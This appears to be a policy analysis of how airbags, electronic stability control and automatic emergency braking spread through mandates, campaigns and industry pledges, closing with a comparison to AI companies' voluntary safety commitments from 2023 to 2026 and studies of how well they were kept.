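In 2001 NHTSA estimated from actual crashes that an airbag alone reduced driver deaths by 14 percent, below the 20 to 40 percent it had forecast in 1984. It estimated that an airbag combined with a lap-and-shoulder belt reduced deaths by 51 percent, which was within the range it had forecast for the combination.

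The error was therefore largest for the people regulators most wanted to help. Regulators had turned to airbags because Americans would not wear belts, but an unbelted driver can slide under or around the bag, or be thrown from the car when it rolls over. Belts alone prevent about 45 percent of deaths, and an airbag alone is only about a third as effective. For a driver who already wears a belt, the airbag removes about a ninth of the remaining risk (6 of 55 percentage points).

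This weakens the case regulators made in the 1970s, when they treated airbags as a substitute for belts and estimated their benefits on that basis. It does not show that airbags were a mistake. NHTSA estimated that they had saved 11,347 drivers and 2,620 front passengers by January 2004. John Graham, a Harvard risk analyst, told a federal hearing in 1997 that the passenger airbag of the time was not acceptable. But he also found that the cost-effectiveness of airbags compared well with that of many accepted measures in preventive medicine, and that the passenger airbag would be much more cost-effective if children rode in the back.

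## Electronic stability control: Sweden without a mandate, America with one, 1995 to 2014

Carmakers began selling electronic stability control in large numbers in 1995, according to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, though no law required it. The device drew wide attention two years later, when a Swedish journalist tipped over a Mercedes A-Class, a new small car, in a swerving test. Mercedes recalled the car and added stability control. By mid-2003, about 15 percent of new cars in Sweden had the device, mostly larger and more expensive ones. In the United States, the share was 10 percent for 2003 models.

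In both countries, stability control went from these low rates to being in nearly every new car. Sweden achieved this through a campaign of persuasion and purchasing, while the United States used a federal mandate to complete the spread. Like an airbag, stability control mainly benefits the buyer, but it is hard to demonstrate in a showroom because drivers often don't notice when it activates.

### Sweden's campaign

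*Costs and Benefits of Electronic Stability Control in Selected G20 Countries* (Hynd, Wallbank and colleagues, 2019) takes its account of the campaign from a 2009 paper by Krafft, Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall. Tingvall was director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration, the government agency that led the campaign, so the account is largely the organizers' own.

| When | Who | What they did |
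|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Road administration and the insurer Folksam, with a car magazine | Published the first Swedish crash results and advised all buyers to choose a car with stability control |
| March 2003 | Road administration and Folksam | Began buying only cars that had it, and announced that cars their staff rented would soon need it too |
| Later in 2003 | Road administration | Urged carmakers and importers to make it standard, especially on models they were about to launch |
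| Late 2004 | Head of the road administration | Wrote to all carmakers and importers asking them to stop selling cars without it as soon as possible |
| 2004–05 | Workplace safety regulator | Added it to the points its inspectors raised with employers |
| 2005 | Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program | Strongly recommended it to consumers, at the road administration's suggestion |
| From 2005 | A commission on winter crashes, including the tire industry | Members committed themselves to buying and using only cars with it |
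| 2007 | Folksam | Adjusted its premiums according to whether a car had it |

The government also required stability control in its purchasing contract with car importers. The share of new cars fitted with it passed 90 percent four years after the campaign began and reached about 98 percent by late 2008.

The rate was 69 percent in December 2004, so about two-thirds of the increase took place in the first 18 months. Folksam's premiums and Euro NCAP's recommendation came too late to explain that part, and the letter of late 2004 can explain little of it. The likelier causes are the publicity, the talks with importers and the change in what large organizations bought. Insurers oversaw half of all car rentals in Sweden, and rental companies bought a sizable share of new cars, so a few purchasing policies could affect many sales.

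At the end of 2004, the fitment rate was 30 to 40 percent in the other Nordic countries and as low as 10 percent in Europe as a whole. If Sweden would otherwise have matched its neighbors, the campaign had added 30 to 40 percentage points by then. That estimate is generous, because stability control came first to large cars and Swedes bought many of them, but car size alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

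Sweden had no mandate, but its government was very active. In *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009), a report by the European road safety group ETSC, Tingvall said the road administration had acted as an "informed customer." According to a Swedish Road Administration (2009) presentation, a car that the agency's staff rented for less than six months had to have stability control, a driver's seat-belt reminder and a five-star Euro NCAP rating for occupant protection. Persuasion and purchasing were the tools available to Sweden because, like West Germany in the 1980s, it could not set vehicle standards on its own.

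The Australian state of Victoria tried something similar. Its public injury insurer, the Transport Accident Commission, ran television advertisements from February 2007 and helped pay for a test track so that carmakers could tune their systems in Australia. It also brought the state coroner to a Melbourne shopping center to explain which fatal crashes stability control might have prevented. The share of new cars in Victoria with the device as standard rose from 1.5 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2010. But the share also exceeded 60 percent in the rest of the country, where the campaign was weaker, and an Australian mandate was due in 2011. Carmakers therefore had other reasons to add the device, which makes Victoria weaker evidence for campaigns than Sweden.

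### What crash-test ratings reward

Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars and published the results since 1997. In the 2000s it tested about 30 models a year, usually the best-selling version of each, and gave separate scores of up to five stars for protecting adult occupants and pedestrians. ETSC reports that the average car earned two stars for occupant protection when the tests began. By 2008, 90 percent of the tested new cars earned four or five. Some of that improvement came from stricter European law rather than the ratings.

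Seat belt reminders show more clearly how ratings work. From 2002 a car could earn up to three extra points for these reminders, which could lift it from four stars to five. The share of new cars with a reminder for the driver rose from 56 percent in 2005 to 70 percent in 2008. It was 97 percent among executive cars but only 68 percent among the smallest.

The ratings did much less for people outside the car. New cars sold in the European Union in 2008 earned on average 88 percent of the available points for protecting occupants but only 36 percent for protecting pedestrians. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but one would expect such a gap if buyers pay for their own safety and seldom for a stranger's. Sweden had the highest share of new cars with five stars for occupant protection and the second-lowest share with three stars for pedestrian protection, partly because Swedes preferred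 big cars.

In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced the separate scores with one overall rating. Buyers wanted stars for their own safety, but protecting pedestrians now helped a car earn them, which gave carmakers a reason to do it. Ratings proposed for AI developers raise the same question of whose safety a score covers. From January 2009, according to SWOV, a car also needed stability control to earn five stars.

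Without a mandate, many new cars in Europe still lacked stability control by then. Euro NCAP's *ESC Fitment Survey 2008* (2008) found "huge differences" between countries in how widely carmakers offered it. Hynd and colleagues report that in the five largest Western European markets in 2009, all executive and luxury cars had stability control, as did about 90 percent of mid-size cars, but only about 25 percent of small ones. In March 2009 the European Parliament voted to require it on new models from November 2011 and on all new cars from November 2014. The mandate changed almost nothing in Sweden, but it added stability control to most of the small cars sold elsewhere in Europe.

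### The American rule

American regulators had also started with a rating. In 2001 NHTSA began publishing a score for how easily each vehicle would roll over, based on its width and the height of its center of gravity. Carmakers responded by widening many sport utility vehicles, but buyers still wanted tall vehicles with high ground clearance, which partly offset the improvement. Rollovers killed more than 10,000 of the 33,000 vehicle occupants who died in 2004.

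In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue a rule against rollovers by April 2009. The agency proposed one in September 2006 and completed it in April 2007, two years early. *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) combines the product plans that NHTSA requested from seven manufacturers in the summer of 2006 with the agency's own estimates for the other companies.

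| Model year | New vehicles with stability control, actual or planned before the rule | Required by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10% | |
| 2004 | 16% | |
| 2005 | 19% | |
| 2006 | 29% | |
| 2007 | 42% (planned) | |
| 2008 | 52% (planned) | |
| 2009 | 60% (planned) | 55% |
| 2010 | 64% (planned) | 75% |
| 2011 | 71% (planned) | 95% |
| 2012 | | 100% |

The rule therefore required less in its first year than the industry as a whole already planned. Balavich, Gregory and colleagues, in *Installation Patterns for Emerging Safety Technologies 2000-2015*, count stability control as standard or optional on almost 90 percent of 2009 models. The industry planned to install it on 60 percent of vehicles, which suggests that many of the cars without it were models that offered it as an option the buyer or dealer had not ordered. For those models, the mandate removed a choice and required little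 new engineering.

### What the mandate added

NHTSA estimated that stability control would save 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. The agency credited the rule only with raising installation from 71 to 100 percent.

| Per year | Carmakers' own plans | Added by the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 3,772–7,077 | 1,547–2,534 | 5,319–9,611 |
| Injuries prevented | 108,999–172,282 | 46,896–65,801 | 155,895–238,083 |

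Without the mandate, 35 percent of passenger cars and 23 percent of light trucks would have lacked stability control in 2011. At the sales NHTSA assumed, that was about 2.8 million cars and 2.1 million trucks a year. Most of them would already have had antilock brakes, which stability control relies on, so adding it cost $111 per vehicle. But 14 percent of passenger cars would have had neither system, and adding both cost $479. Given what happened in Europe, these were probably among the cheapest cars.

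NHTSA put the total cost at $985 million a year, an average of $58 per new vehicle. But the rule changed nothing on 71 percent of those vehicles, and the average for the 4.9 million it did change was about $200. More than half of the total was spent on the 1.2 million vehicles that also needed antilock brakes. A mandate with a low average cost can therefore still add noticeably to the price of a basic car.

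Even so, the benefits were large relative to the cost. After subtracting savings on property damage and traffic delays, NHTSA estimated a cost of about $180,000 to $450,000 for each life saved, counting injuries as fractions of a life. It valued preventing a death at $3.75 million.

These figures depend on what would have happened without a rule, and NHTSA's assumption could be wrong in either direction. The agency assumed that fitment would stay at 71 percent after 2011, although carmakers planned to raise it by seven points that year alone. At that pace, nearly all new vehicles would have had the device by 2015, and the rule would have added it to about 8 million vehicles in total from the 2012 model year on, instead of nearly 5 million every year. But the companies made their plans after Congress had ordered a rollover rule, so the 71 percent may already include some effect of the coming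 mandate. Small cars might also have lagged for years, as they did in Europe.

### A regulator that followed the market

The stability control rule took less than seven months to go from proposal to final text, whereas the airbag requirement took more than 20 years. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) explain the difference in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. NHTSA had largely stopped writing new standards by the mid-1980s, after courts and drivers resisted its early attempts to force new technology. It concentrated on recalling defective cars, which judges and politicians accepted far more readily.

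NHTSA returned to writing rules around 2000, mostly because Congress told it to. But the new rules usually required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, so companies had little reason to sue and courts had little reason to strike the rules down. Mashaw and Harfst cite stability control as an example and say such technologies "may well have reached near universal deployment" without the agency. They consider NHTSA's approach a successful adaptation to a hostile legal system, but one that may have led to more deaths by letting industry set the timetable.

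The stability control figures support much of this account. Sweden's experience also shows that near-universal installation was possible without a mandate, at least with a determined government campaign. But the technology's gradual spread left many deaths that it could have prevented. By NHTSA's estimates, giving stability control to the 71 percent of 2006 vehicles that lacked it would have saved roughly 3,800 to 6,800 lives over those vehicles' lifetimes, more than twice as many as the rule was expected to save for each later model year. However, a mandate for 2006 models would have been needed by about 2004, when the first crash studies had only just appeared and suppliers were equipping one new vehicle in six.

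The agency also based its technical requirements on systems already on sale. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) requires at least "the capabilities of current production systems." Its steering test checks whether a car spins out when its rear wheels lose grip. The rule has no test for understeer, in which the front wheels lose grip and the car goes straight on in a bend, because NHTSA had no reliable one and thought that developing it would take several more years. The agency instead required carmakers to include equipment and software capable of correcting understeer.

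Joan Claybrook, the former head of NHTSA who had opposed Ford's airbag concession, thought the stability control rule was far too lenient. In *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* (2007), she objected that every system on the road was more advanced than the rule required. The agency had left out the understeer test and roll stability control, which detects when a vehicle is starting to tip. She feared that carmakers would switch to cheaper systems, and argued that the estimate of lives saved was too high because it was based on the better systems already on sale.

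NHTSA replied that carmakers were very unlikely to remove abilities that all their systems already had. This was plausible, since the rule already required the parts that made up most of the cost. Delaying the rule would also have meant another 1,500 or more avoidable deaths for each model year, by the agency's own count. Claybrook's stronger point is that a minimum set at the level of current products does nothing to improve them. Any further progress had to come from competition or a later rule.

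### How well stability control works

Researchers rarely know how far each car has traveled and on what roads, so they usually cannot compare crashes per mile. Most use a method called induced exposure. They count crashes that stability control might prevent, such as rollovers, and crashes that it could not, such as being hit from behind. The second count stands in for the amount of driving. Suppose cars with stability control had 50 rollovers for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, and cars without it had 100. The odds ratio is (50 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 1,000) = 0.5, which researchers report as a 50 percent reduction in rollovers.

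Early studies found large reductions in crashes. The first Swedish study found 22 percent fewer crashes overall, 32 percent fewer on wet roads and 38 percent fewer on snow, according to the European Commission. GoAuto's *ENCAP calls for ESP* (2005) reported that Euro NCAP relied on the Swedish work, along with a Japanese estimate of 30 to 35 percent, when it urged buyers to choose the device. In its analysis for the 2007 rule, NHTSA estimated that the device reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles.

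But the estimates vary widely. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) collected the published studies. The Japanese one, by Aga and Okada, covered only three Toyota models and gave no margin of error. Dang compared the same car models before and after they got the device and found 43 percent fewer rollovers in Florida but 82 percent fewer in Missouri. Fildes and colleagues found 54 percent fewer single-car injury crashes in Sweden but only 14 percent fewer in Finland, which has similar winters. Some of this variation is chance, since rollovers are rare, but it also suggests that the estimates depend on which cars and crashes the researchers compare.

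af Wåhlberg and Dorn think the method tends to exaggerate the benefit. People who chose stability control as an expensive option may have been more careful drivers, and studies of new systems would miss any offsetting behavior that develops later.

The latest federal evaluation, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), deals with part of this problem by using 136 vehicle models that went from no stability control to having it as standard, with no other major safety or body change at the same time. Buyers of the later versions got the device whether or not they cared about it. In police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015, vehicles with the device had a 47.7 percent lower risk that their crash was a single-vehicle rollover with no earlier harmful event, after adjusting for vehicle type and speed before the crash. Adjusting for speed makes the comparison fairer in one way,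 but the estimate leaves out any harm from stability control leading people to drive faster. The vehicles with the device were also newer. Webb measured the effect of stability control in general and did not test whether systems met or exceeded the federal standard, so the evaluation cannot settle Claybrook's complaint.

If stability control worked as well as such studies imply, national death rates should have fallen as it spread. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2023) checked this with American data from 1991 to 2021. Deaths in the relevant kinds of crashes were generally falling before stability control arrived and fell more slowly afterward. The effect on rollovers was at most two-thirds of earlier estimates. They found no effect on single-vehicle crashes as a whole, and the result for all fatal crashes depended on the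 type of analysis.

National trends are a crude way to measure the effect of stability control. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved Annually by Electronic Stability Control* (2011) estimates that the device saved 684 lives in 2009, about 2 percent of the deaths in crashes involving passenger vehicles in a typical year of that decade. A change in how much people drove, or in what they drove, could easily hide an effect of that size. Such changes would hide the effect less easily toward 2021, when most vehicles on the road probably had the device. Taken together, the evidence leaves little doubt that stability control prevents rollovers, but its benefit across all crashes could be well below the early estimates.

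The American mandate would be justified even if stability control were much less effective than NHTSA expected. If each life saved is valued at $3.75 million, a rule costing $985 million a year breaks even when it prevents about 260 deaths a year. NHTSA expected it to prevent at least 1,171 in rollovers alone, so the rule would roughly break even at less than a quarter of the expected effectiveness.

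### Countries with neither route

Stability control was finished and fairly cheap, but it did not automatically reach buyers elsewhere. In 2009 Hong Kong's Consumer Council warned that some cars sold there lacked it, although the same models had it in other countries. Buyers often could not order it as an option, and they could not add it later.

In January 2018, seven members of the G20 group of large economies still had no stability control mandate in force: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. In a study funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies, Hynd and colleagues estimated that requiring the device on new cars in all seven from 2020 would save about 42,000 lives by 2030. They estimated that another 47,500 would have been saved if earlier rules had put it in every car on those countries' roads by 2020. The device cost only about $50 on a car that already had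 antilock brakes.

Counting only prevented deaths, the benefits were 3.7 times the cost in South Africa and 2.5 times in China, but 0.7 times in Mexico and 0.3 times in Indonesia. A rule that was well worth its cost in the United States might not have been in Indonesia, where many new cars still lacked antilock brakes and would have needed those first.

Under a voluntary agreement in China, 12 major domestic brands were to install the device from January 2018. By 2019, when Hynd and colleagues published their report, Argentina and Brazil had announced that they would require it from 2020, and India had committed to requiring it from 2022.

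## Automatic emergency braking: an industry pledge, then a mandate, 2016 to 2026

Other carmakers had agreed to install a safety device without a law before China's did. In March 2016, 20 companies that together sold more than 99 percent of new cars in the United States promised to make automatic emergency braking standard. The device uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and brakes the car if the driver does not brake hard enough. This voluntary pledge was like those that AI companies began making in 2023, and every company that signed it met its main target. The American government ordered a mandate anyway, because the pledge required much less than the technology could eventually do.

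### What the carmakers promised

NHTSA and IIHS challenged the industry to make the pledge in September 2015. According to IIHS (2016), the companies promised to put automatic braking on virtually all vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded by the production year that began in September 2022. The deadline for heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds, was September 2025. "Virtually all" meant 95 percent of production, and cars with manual transmissions did not count until 2024.

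The pledge set a low performance level. IIHS ran two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour, and a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in either test or by 5 in both, even if the car still hit the target. The pledge did not cover pedestrians, darkness or highway speeds, and carmakers attested that their own systems qualified. Even so, IIHS estimated from its research that systems at this level would reduce rear-end crashes by 40 percent.

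The reporting was much stricter. Every year each company reported in a standard format how many vehicles it had built and how many met the pledge, and anyone could read the filings on a government website. NHTSA and IIHS published the percentages by company, and the testing organization Consumer Reports helped monitor progress.

### How fast the brakes spread

*Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) has the best figures for the whole period. It comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, and covers nine companies with about 80 percent of the American market. The pledge covered only the first of the four features below.

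| Model year | Automatic braking | Automatic braking for pedestrians | Automatic high beams | Blind-spot warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4% | 1% | 8% | 25% |
| 2016 | 9% | 6% | 13% | 32% |
| 2017 | 25% | 19% | 28% | 38% |
| 2018 | 39% | 30% | 42% | 44% |
| 2019 | 56% | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| 2020 | 71% | 64% | 68% | 61% |
| 2021 | 80% | 73% | 75% | 66% |
| 2022 | 85% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| 2023 (to July) | 94% | 92% | 90% | 73% |

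PARTS calls the pledge "instrumental" in the rise of automatic braking, though its members include the regulator that arranged the pledge and companies that signed it. There is some support for that view, since blind-spot warning was on six times as many vehicles as automatic braking in 2015 but had fallen behind by 2019. However, automatic high beams spread almost as fast as automatic braking without any pledge. A camera behind the windshield can run both, so the pledge may have put cameras into cars and helped spread other features that use them, or cheaper cameras might have spread automatic braking anyway. Ratings also encouraged carmakers, since both NHTSA and IIHS gave credit for automatic braking during these years.

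The slowest companies provide better evidence that the pledge mattered.

| Share of light vehicles that met the pledge, year to August | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56% | 90% | 92% | 97% | 97% | 95%+ | 95%+ |
| Ford | 1–2% | 6% | 65% | 91% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| General Motors | 20% | 24% | 29% | 47% | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 43% | 96% | 96% |
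| Porsche | 0% | 8% | 38% | 55% | 59% | 70% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 75% | 99% |

By 2019, Toyota was putting automatic braking on nearly all its cars, but GM and Fiat Chrysler still left it off most of theirs. Competition had evidently not been enough to make them follow. Fiat Chrysler caught up in 2022 and GM in 2023. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) lists GM, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati, Porsche and Kia as the last five to equip 95 percent of their light-duty vehicles, all in the final year the pledge allowed.

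Publicity may have helped automakers meet the pledge. It set no targets for the years before the deadline, but the annual figures showed which automakers were behind. In IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), David Friedman of Consumer Reports singled out Fiat Chrysler and demanded a plan. Two years later, the share of the company's vehicles with automatic emergency braking had risen from 14 to 96 percent. But it must have planned many of its 2022 models before that criticism, so the approaching deadline probably did more.

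Some of the zeros are misleading because the published percentages measured compliance with the pledge, not the share of cars with automatic braking. Consumer Reports found automatic braking on all of Jaguar Land Rover's 2021 models, but the company had not reported that its systems met the pledge's performance level.

### Was the pledge faster than a rule?

NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than regulation could, because it did not expect to be able to enforce a requirement before 2025. NHTSA (2020) repeated the estimate and credited the voluntary approach with "significantly faster deployment."

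This is plausible but hard to verify. The mandate that eventually followed will not apply until 2029 at the earliest, but it requires far more than the pledge did, and the agency had less reason to hurry once carmakers had promised to act. The stability control rule is a fairer comparison because, like the pledge, it required roughly what carmakers could already build. Congress ordered that rule in 2005, and it covered every new light vehicle by September 2011. Six years from 2016 would have been 2022, the year the pledge's deadline began to apply. So the pledge probably saved time only if the agency would have taken longer than it did with stability control.

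### What the brakes achieved

Automatic braking reduced crashes into the car ahead by 49 percent, according to a study reported by MITRE (2025), the research organization that runs PARTS. The study matched carmakers' equipment records to 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. The reduction was 46 percent for 2015–17 models and 52 percent for 2021–23 models, so the systems improved even though the pledge did not require them to. A follow-up, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, found up to 60 percent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

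The same study found that pedestrian systems reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 percent. IIHS had earlier estimated a 25 to 27 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes. One reason for the modest effect is that most pedestrian systems worked poorly in the dark, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022), and about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

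Pedestrian braking is a partial counterexample to the idea that devices with external benefits need a mandate to spread. It reached 92 percent of new vehicles without a mandate or a pledge, probably because it used much of the same equipment as ordinary automatic braking and helped a car win safety awards. But it was much less effective than ordinary automatic braking. Detecting a person at night is harder than detecting a car, and buyers also had little reason to pay for a solution that would mostly save strangers.

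### Where the pledge stopped

The carmakers kept closely to the terms of their pledge, but gaps in those terms left many heavier vehicles without automatic braking. By August 2023, only 6 percent of GM's vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds had it, compared with 47 percent at Stellantis and 78 percent at Ford. In the 2016 announcement, carmakers had promised it on virtually all vehicles in this class. But by 2023 IIHS was describing the 2025 target as 95 percent of a company's whole production, including the heavier vehicles. GM already met that target because it built so many lighter vehicles that the heavy ones hardly affected its average.

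Reporting also ended too soon, since a company no longer had to file figures once it reached 95 percent. Honda reached 96 percent in 2021, then slipped to 93 percent because of supply problems. The public learned of the drop only because Honda kept reporting. BMW and Tesla filed nothing that year. Nothing suggests that either cut back, but companies can abandon a pledge most easily once people stop checking, as Ford did in 1964 when it quietly dropped its crankcase ventilation.

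The low performance level mattered most. NHTSA said in 2024 that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage happen in crashes above 25 miles per hour, the top speed of the pledge's tests. With named firms, a date, a measurable promise and published figures, the pledge brought a useful, profitable device to nearly all new light vehicles. Carmakers could have raised the performance level together once the technology improved, but the pledge did not commit them to do so.

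### The 2024 mandate

Congress ordered a rule in the infrastructure law of November 2021, and NHTSA published it in May 2024. The rule, attached to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), differs from the pledge in almost every respect.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 95% of production | Every new light vehicle up to 10,000 pounds |
| Result in tests | Slow down by 5 or 10 mph | No contact at all |
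| Highest test speed, car ahead | 25 mph | 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Covered, in daylight and darkness |
| Who is responsible for checking | The carmaker attests | The regulator can test and enforce |
| Deadline | Year from September 2022 | September 2029 |

Systems must also brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 miles per hour and for a pedestrian at speeds up to 45. Two more tests check that the car does not brake when nothing is in the way.

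NHTSA gave several reasons for not relying on voluntary measures. About 90 percent of new light vehicles had automatic braking in 2022, but only about 65 percent could pass the somewhat harder tests in the agency's rating program. Pedestrian deaths had risen from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019. The agency also doubted that ratings would work as well for a feature that protects "someone other than a vehicle occupant." It noted that only about 70 percent of vehicles had stability control or rear cameras while those devices were part of its ratings. This comparison is weak because carmakers were still adding stability control quickly when the mandate took over.

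The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It expected the cost to be low, about $354 million a year or roughly $23 a vehicle, mostly because nearly all new cars already had the basic equipment.

### The carmakers' objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. It argued that no carmaker could reliably avoid all contact at the required speeds. It wanted NHTSA to allow contact below about 6 miles per hour, lower the top test speeds, and let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs.

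NHTSA (2024) rejected these requests that November. It said that the law allowed technology-forcing rules and that one car it tested had met the requirements, although the car cost less than the market average and its maker had not designed it to meet them. Responding to the same evidence, the Alliance said that the car had failed some runs of the hardest test. The objection is serious because the rule allows no failed runs, and a company must be confident that every car it sells would pass.

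But the industry's systems were improving fast. In IIHS tests at about 43 miles per hour, 10 percent of 2023 models avoided a stationary vehicle on every run, compared with 56 percent of 2024 models. IIHS was introducing a harder rating test at the time, and NHTSA had just proposed its rule, so either could have prompted the improvement. The Alliance argued that the 2023 test cars were poor evidence because their makers had designed them only to meet the 2016 pledge. If so, some companies saw no need to do more than the pledge required.

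The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, also said the rule would "make vehicles more expensive" without really improving safety. NHTSA replied that it had fully considered the costs. The rule's costs would exceed its benefits only if they were several times what the agency expected or if the rule prevented far fewer deaths. At $3.75 million per life, the value NHTSA used for stability control in 2007, saving 362 lives a year would justify spending about $85 on each of 16 million new vehicles, even before counting injuries.

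### A paused case and a proposed delay

On January 17, 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the new administration told agencies to review recent rules, and in February the transport department asked the court to pause the case. The court agreed. In March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing to propose giving carmakers two more years to comply.

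NHTSA proposed the two-year delay on November 24, 2026. The agency still has to take public comments for 60 days and then decide, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, sounds final. If NHTSA adopts the change, the deadline for large carmakers will move from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline was still in force in early December 2026.

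NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These results are relevant, but they are a poor guide to what carmakers could build by 2029, because companies had designed most of those models before the rule was final.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organizations and insurers, points out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But this doesn't address the carmakers' difficulty with the speeds and darkness in the new tests. A stronger argument against the delay is that, by NHTSA's 2024 estimate, two model years of vehicles that fall short of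 the standard would result in about 700 more deaths over those vehicles' lifetimes. The number would be smaller if many cars met the standard early, or if carmakers really could not meet it by 2029.

Congress required the rule but let the transport department set the deadline. The department can therefore postpone it without a new law, as it repeatedly did with airbags. This gives carmakers reason to delay spending on better night-time detection.

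## AI developers' pledges and how far the comparison with cars holds, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about the AI models they were building. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. Like the carmakers' braking pledge of 2016, this was an agreement between a government and most of an industry's leading firms, with no legal penalty for breaking it. But it lacked the braking pledge's deadline, test and yearly figures for each company.

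The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model. The other promises were to mark AI-generated sound and images, to publish what their models could and could not do, to study risks to society, and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies said they would keep these promises until laws covered the same issues.

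### How well companies kept the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

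The average company scored 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It reports which uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
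| Its red-teaming covers every risk the pledge names | 2 |
| It has a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company told the public what its models could do, which is also a form of advertising, and Wang and colleagues credit market forces for this result. Far fewer showed that they were doing things a customer would never notice. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper elsewhere gives 22.9 percent, which cannot be right. If the other five companies each met at most two of the three conditions, the average could not exceed 21 percent.)

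The promise on watermarks and provenance, which did not cover text, got the highest average, 92 percent, but half of the companies made no sound or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that did averaged 84 percent.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its weights well but does not disclose this scores zero. They also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fit the first group's existing business better.

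### The Seoul commitments

A more specific pledge followed in May 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each framework would set the threshold at which a severe risk became intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all."

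Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still published no framework by late 2025. All 20 carmakers that signed the braking pledge met its main target, which was much harder than publishing a document.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33, and Cohere lowest at 8. The median was 18 percent. The researchers call their standard aspirational, so low scores were to be expected from a young industry. But a company that copied the best provision in any rival's framework on each point would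 have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. (The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework that came third, that of the Emirati company G42.)

Much of the weakness is in the wording. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" pausing development or will act "as appropriate," which makes the promise almost impossible to break. Several companies also measure their risk against what competitors are doing, so their standards could all slip together. Companies may not follow even a good framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without the document that should have contained them.

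By mid-2026, some developers were retreating from their strongest pledge, which was to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped it. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had signed in Seoul but had still not published a framework two years later.

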